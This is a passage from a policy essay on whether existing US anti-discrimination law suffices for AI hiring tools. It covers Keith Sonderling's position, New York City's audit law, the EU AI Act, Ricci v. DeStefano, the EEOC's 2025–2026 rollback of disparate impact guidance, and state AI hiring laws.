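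Sonderling did see some benefit in mandatory audits. An employer that has to test a tool may discover a disparity and correct it before the tool rejects anyone. This concession weakens the claim that new AI rules would do harm, at least for rules that require audits.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Cornell researchers and others, found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from only 13, as Kelley and Rogers report. These figures don't establish how many employers broke the law, although Kelley and Rogers conclude that the overwhelming majority of the city's employers chose not to comply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. A company with no posted audit may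 be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its recruiters have the final say. Sonderling reads federal law as covering even a tool that merely assists the recruiter.

Enforcement was weak too. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. New York's experience is good evidence against a narrow law that depends on complaints, but it provides little evidence of how a broad, well-enforced law would work.

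The European Union has gone much further. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and classes most recruitment and selection tools as high-risk. Vendors must test and document these tools before selling them, while in the United States a court usually considers a tool only after someone claims harm. Sonderling told Rocket-Hire that the Act gives vendors more "skin in the game" than they have in America. The hiring rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Kelley and Rogers blame this style of regulation for Europe's failure to produce a Google or an Apple. The AI Act can't have caused that, since both companies were giants long before it existed. Compliance costs may well hurt small vendors, though.

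### Applicants who never find out

Sonderling himself has described the most serious problem with relying on existing law. He told Bloomberg Law in 2021 that enforcement had been difficult because people don't know that employers are using the technology on them. It is hard to file a charge or sue over a decision without knowing that software made it. Derek Mobley had a clue because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., but most applicants get an email during office hours or no reply at all. None of the three federal statutes requires employers to tell applicants that software scored their applications.

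Sonderling pointed to the commissioner charge, which doesn't require a complaint from a worker. But a commissioner still has to learn about the tool from someone, and he hoped people would "come forward armed with this information". He said the EEOC has limited resources to watch nearly every employer in the country.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, wants laws that require employers to disclose their use of these tools. Disclosure matters most for disabled applicants. A woman with facial paralysis can't ask for a different interview format if she doesn't know the software scores smiling. The EEOC could recommend such notice in 2022, but it couldn't make notice mandatory through a guidance document.

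Most of Sonderling's objections to AI laws don't apply to a disclosure law. Such a law needs no new test for discrimination and no expertise in machine learning, and it would help people use Title VII rather than distract them from it. The practical objections are stronger. Employers would have to follow different rules in different states, and applicants would learn almost nothing if every job advertisement stated that the company "may use automated tools". A useful notice would have to specify what the tool measures.

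Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, would go further than Sonderling and make self-audits compulsory. According to The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), employers would remove race, gender and age from each application and store them in a separate database. Recruiters wouldn't see the data, but regulators could use it to measure disparate impact. Ajunwa also wants outside auditors. Sonderling advises employers to do something close to this voluntarily. JD Supra reports that witnesses at the EEOC's 2023 hearing disagreed about whether to require audits or only recommend them.

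### Amending Title VII, or overriding the states

Other critics would amend existing law instead of writing a separate one for AI. LeRoy (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, proposes defining artificial intelligence in Title VII and adding a few words to the statute's definition of an employment agency to include "any person who uses" AI. LeRoy shares Sonderling's doubts about laws that regulate the technology itself. He also concedes that there isn't yet convincing evidence of widespread discrimination by AI hiring tools, and defends the amendment as prevention.

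LeRoy examines a sample report from a screening product to show how little an employer can see. The applicant's five component scores average about 73, but the overall rating is 86. Unequal weights could explain the difference, but the report doesn't give them. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that such opacity makes causation harder to prove and that disparate impact law is indispensable but increasingly inadequate without changes.

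LeRoy's wording may not do what he wants, because he attaches the new phrase to the agents of people who find workers for employers. A vendor that only scores applications could still argue, as Judge Lin held in Workday's case, that screening applicants isn't the same as finding them.

Kelley and Rogers generally answer calls to give agencies more power by saying that agencies haven't yet made full use of the powers they have. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants a new regulator, but it doesn't resolve the question of vendors' liability. Kelley and Rogers themselves complain that the EEOC told courts one thing about it and employers another. A clear amendment would settle the question.

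They do support some legislation. They want Congress to set a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, or else to pause new AI laws for a few years while it studies whether Title VII and the ADA are enough. They admit that a pause could let harmful practices spread and end in a rushed law anyway. They also suggest letting the parties choose which state's rules govern them. This is hard to take seriously for hiring, because an applicant has no contract yet and the employer would choose.

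In 2024 Sonderling made a different prediction, telling Rocket-Hire that he expected no federal AI law on hiring, only a patchwork of state and local ones. He compared it to pay transparency, where a few large states required employers to publish salary ranges and many national companies then did so everywhere. He advised employers to adopt the likely requirements early, including audits and consent. If they do, the strictest large states will in effect set the national standard, so the lack of a federal law would not amount to deregulation.

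### When a self-audit finds a problem

An employer has to know what it may do with an audit's results, whether the audit is voluntary or compulsory, and the law offers less help than Sonderling's advice implies. Title VII bans the simplest correction, adjusting scores by group, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricts when an employer may discard test results because of racial disparities.

The city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. About 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The majority held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact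 case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

The majority left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. This supports Sonderling's advice to test a tool before using it. Suppose an employer tests its résumé screener on old applications and finds that a ten-year experience requirement excludes many women. It can reduce the requirement to five years for everyone before opening the vacancy. An employer that waits until the screener has produced a shortlist, then discards the list because it includes too few women, is much closer to New Haven's position.

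Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish redesigning a test from adjusting its scores. A developer can drop a feature such as zip code for all applicants, which looks like redesigning a test. A developer can also use data on sex to retrain the model until men and women advance at similar rates. The finished model may not use an applicant's sex as an input, but the developer used sex to choose its weights, and a rejected man could argue that this amounts to adjusting scores. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang discuss the legal constraints on employers who switch to a less discriminatory method and argue that AI can help them switch. The EEOC has never issued an opinion letter explaining which of these corrections are lawful. Such a letter, if approved by a vote of the commission, could protect employers who relied on it from liability under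 Title VII.

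## Does the argument hold when federal guidance and enforcement are withdrawn?

The EEOC is unlikely to write such a letter soon because it has been withdrawing guidance since January 2025. Sonderling's claim that existing law applies to AI hiring tools doesn't depend on the agency, since only Congress can repeal the statutes. His claim that existing law is sufficient is more vulnerable to the withdrawal, because he assumed that the government would explain the law to employers and enforce it.

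### What the EEOC has withdrawn

The EEOC took its AI documents off its website in January 2025, within days of Donald Trump's return to office. Trump also removed two Democratic commissioners, including Burrows, and the agency had no quorum for much of that year, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate impact liability in employment, lending and housing. An internal EEOC memo then set out a plan to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of September.

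A second Republican commissioner later restored the quorum, and in October 2026 the new majority under Chair Andrea Lucas rescinded 2012 guidance on criminal records. That guidance had warned employers that rejecting everyone with a conviction could have a disparate impact by race. Background-check software can automatically reject every applicant with a conviction. In the EEOC's announcement, Lucas warned employers not to treat the rescission as a license.

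The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines next. The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By late October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records of hiring results by race, sex and ethnic group. Investigators need those records to judge a tool by its results, as Sonderling recommends. The EEOC says its rescission won't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department is one of those agencies, so Sonderling will have some say over what happens to its version.

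On July 21, 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. The agency argues that this data "is unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), but it has long used the data to choose its enforcement priorities (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The loss would be modest for AI hiring tools. The reports can't show that a tool is biased, because they count the people a company employs, not the people its software rejected. But they can show that a company employs far fewer women than its competitors do, which might give a commissioner a reason to ask about its software.

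### Suing without the agency

Withdrawing federal guidance and enforcement does not change Title VII. As Ogletree stresses, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. When the EEOC closes a charge, the worker normally receives a notice of the right to sue and has 90 days to file.

That right is worth very little to many rejected applicants. Most claims about biased hiring software are likely to be disparate impact claims, for which courts can award back pay but not damages for distress. The résumé screener, for example, advanced 40 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. If one in ten of them would have got a job paying $60,000, the women lost four jobs, or $240,000 in a year's pay. Divided among the 320 women the screener rejected, that is $750 each, before a court subtracts what they earned elsewhere. A statistical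 expert would cost many times as much, so hardly anyone would sue alone.

Applicants can try to sue as a group, but they lack the EEOC's advantages. The agency can demand an employer's records before filing suit. It can seek relief for many people without asking a court to certify a class, and a worker's agreement to arbitrate disputes doesn't bind it. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have spent years trying to get data that the EEOC could have demanded from employers during an investigation.

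The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination, and it could easily bring a case against an employer that sets its software to reject women over 55. Disabled applicants can still demand accommodation under the ADA. But an employer whose model is unintentionally biased, as in Sonderling's training-data example, now has little reason to expect a federal investigation.

Careful employers also lose certainty about how to prove that a test is job-related. The Uniform Guidelines gave them an accepted method, but Ogletree says it's unclear whether courts will keep treating it as persuasive. The firm advises employers to keep analyzing their hiring data, but under attorney-client privilege. Sonderling's self-audits would therefore continue, but applicants may never see them. Privilege has already kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs.

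Acting on an audit has also become riskier. In June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind 1979 guidelines that had protected some employers who found an actual or potential adverse impact and took race- or sex-conscious steps to correct it. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). An employer that drops an unnecessary requirement for everyone shouldn't need that defense, but one that uses data on applicants' sex to retrain a model might have wanted it, especially now that the EEOC is scrutinizing race- and sex-conscious practices more closely, as AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* reports.

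### Does disparate impact law encourage quotas?

Defenders of these changes argue that disparate impact liability causes discrimination. The employer in the earlier example interviews 100 of 200 men but only 60 of 200 women. Proving that the score predicts job performance takes an expensive study, while adding 20 women to the list costs almost nothing and satisfies the four-fifths rule. Doing so is illegal, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it. Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, writing that the law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gave a similar reason when it abandoned disparate impact cases in August 2026.

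In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department turned this objection into a constitutional argument. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" because they allow liability for effects alone (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

Burrows replies that disparate impact law protects workers of every race and both sexes and forbids only unjustified disparities. She cites a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The EEOC sued under disparate impact law during Trump's first term and won a settlement in 2021. The company needed a better test to fix the problem, not a quota. Burrows argues that AI makes the law more valuable, because the law gives employers a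 reason to find out whether the software they bought works at all.

Her reply is convincing about the statute but less so about the Uniform Guidelines. Title VII doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process. Under the guidelines, however, the agencies usually won't act if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, even when one part of it does. That gives an employer a reason to balance its final numbers and keep a discriminatory test. The government could remove this incentive by revising that provision.

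The Justice Department instead wants to narrow the liability itself. It says the law reaches only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that was less harmful and just as effective. Aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related. Under that standard, Duke Power might well have won in 1971 on its vice president's testimony. The opinion, which courts don't have to follow, is therefore very hard to reconcile with *Griggs* and with the "business necessity" test that Congress adopted in 1991.

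Sonderling's argument would be much weaker if liability always required proof of a discriminatory motive, because he advises judging a hiring tool by its results.

The defenders are right that withdrawing guidance does not repeal any law. Closing charges, however, drops particular workers' complaints. Sonderling's model can work without the guidance, since lawyers will still explain Title VII to employers who pay them. It is much harder to see how it can work without investigations, which employers who ignored the advice had reason to fear.

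### The contractor office

Sonderling had left the EEOC before these changes and has no authority over it. In early 2025, he told senators in writing that he had no part in the dismissal of the two commissioners or in the agency's decision to stop processing gender identity charges. His answers are in the Senate HELP Committee's *Nomination of Keith Sonderling to Serve as Deputy Secretary of Labor* (2026), the record of his February 2025 confirmation hearing. The record contains no questions to him about the removal of the AI documents.

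Sonderling's own department houses an office that policed discrimination, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs. It could examine a federal contractor's hiring and pay without waiting for a complaint, which made it well suited to investigating software that applicants don't know about. At the hearing, Senator Patty Murray said the office had recovered more than $260 million for over 250,000 workers and applicants in a decade. In a 2024 case, a financial company agreed to pay $4.2 million over alleged sex discrimination after the office evaluated it.

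In January 2025, Trump revoked the 1965 executive order behind most of this work. On the day of the hearing, Murray said, the office announced plans to cut 90% of its staff. Sonderling replied that he wasn't aware of the report. He said that "not a single U.S. worker" had lost civil rights protection because of the revocation, and that the department would still enforce the laws protecting disabled people and veterans who work for contractors. Title VII still covers contractors' employees, but they lost an agency that could look for discrimination by race or sex before anyone complained.

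Trump decided to revoke the order, and the cuts were planned before the Senate confirmed Sonderling. He was then a senior advisor and told senators that he had no authority over hiring and firing. Murray said Sonderling had told her privately that the department was considering eliminating the office. He became deputy secretary, the department's chief operating officer, in March 2025, so he shares responsibility for any cuts it made after that. Murray said at Sonderling's next confirmation hearing that the department had fired the vast majority of the office's employees by July 2026 (Freking, 2026, *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*).

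### What Sonderling has said since returning to government

In February 2025, Sonderling restated his main claim, telling Senator Jim Banks that any use of AI in the workforce must first comply with longstanding laws, including civil rights laws. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about AI in federal hiring, Sonderling said the same approach should apply to government and private employers. He wanted developers to follow the laws Congress had already passed, "Not new laws yet, not new government bodies". He said the old laws were "not outdated" and that it was the government's job to apply them. That commits him to more than keeping them in place, though his "yet" leaves room for later legislation.

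Senator Andy Kim asked Sonderling about an earlier remark that less enforcement on AI would be a good thing. Sonderling doubted that he had put it exactly that way, and explained that transparent, well-designed software might discriminate less than people do, which would mean less enforcement. On this account, enforcement would fall after the tools improved. The EEOC instead moved to close disparate impact charges without first finding that discrimination had declined.

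His written answers to Senator Ed Markey were more guarded. He acknowledged that AI can lead to unlawful discrimination in hiring and wrote that he hoped the EEOC "continues to give employers guidance" on using it properly. The agency had removed its two main AI documents about a month earlier. Markey asked whether employers should have to tell applicants about AI, test it before use and monitor it afterward. To all three questions, Sonderling replied that he had emphasized the challenges of AI while at the EEOC and that enforcing the EEOC's laws wouldn't be his job. He had recommended such testing as a commissioner, so he could have said more about it without promising to enforce anything. On transparency, he also offered Congress the department's technical assistance.

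*Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL* (Tornone, 2026) still associated Sonderling with business-friendly regulation and self-audits in July 2026. His 2025 testimony can't show whether he supports the retreat from disparate impact, because he gave it two months before Trump's order. Supporting that retreat would fit awkwardly with his years of warning employers that they could be liable for their results regardless of intent.

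### State laws and the federal effort to block them

Ogletree warns employers that state and local rules are tightening while federal ones loosen, so the most demanding jurisdiction increasingly sets the practical standard. Sonderling predicted roughly this in 2024. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and they make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. It also requires them to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties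 for vendors as well as employers, but in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

The new AI rules in California and Illinois resemble Sonderling's position because both states extended an existing discrimination law to AI hiring tools, much as he says Title VII already covers software. California also gives employers a legal reason to audit themselves, which his federal model lacks.

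The Trump administration wants to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order in which he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for federal legislation to override state rules. He singled out Colorado's law and argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2025, he had already ordered the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. An executive order can't strike down a state statute by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts.

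Someone can believe that existing federal laws are sufficient without wanting to stop states from adding to them. Sonderling didn't call for blocking state laws at the February 2025 hearing. He said there that he respects states' right to pass their own laws, but he was talking about a Florida law on union dues. Kelley and Rogers, not Sonderling, propose that federal law override conflicting state rules.

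The two positions also conflict in practice. As the EEOC withdraws, the claim that existing law is sufficient depends more on private suits and the states. Title VII expressly preserves present and future state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. A federal ban on state rules for AI hiring would therefore change the framework that Sonderling has spent years defending.
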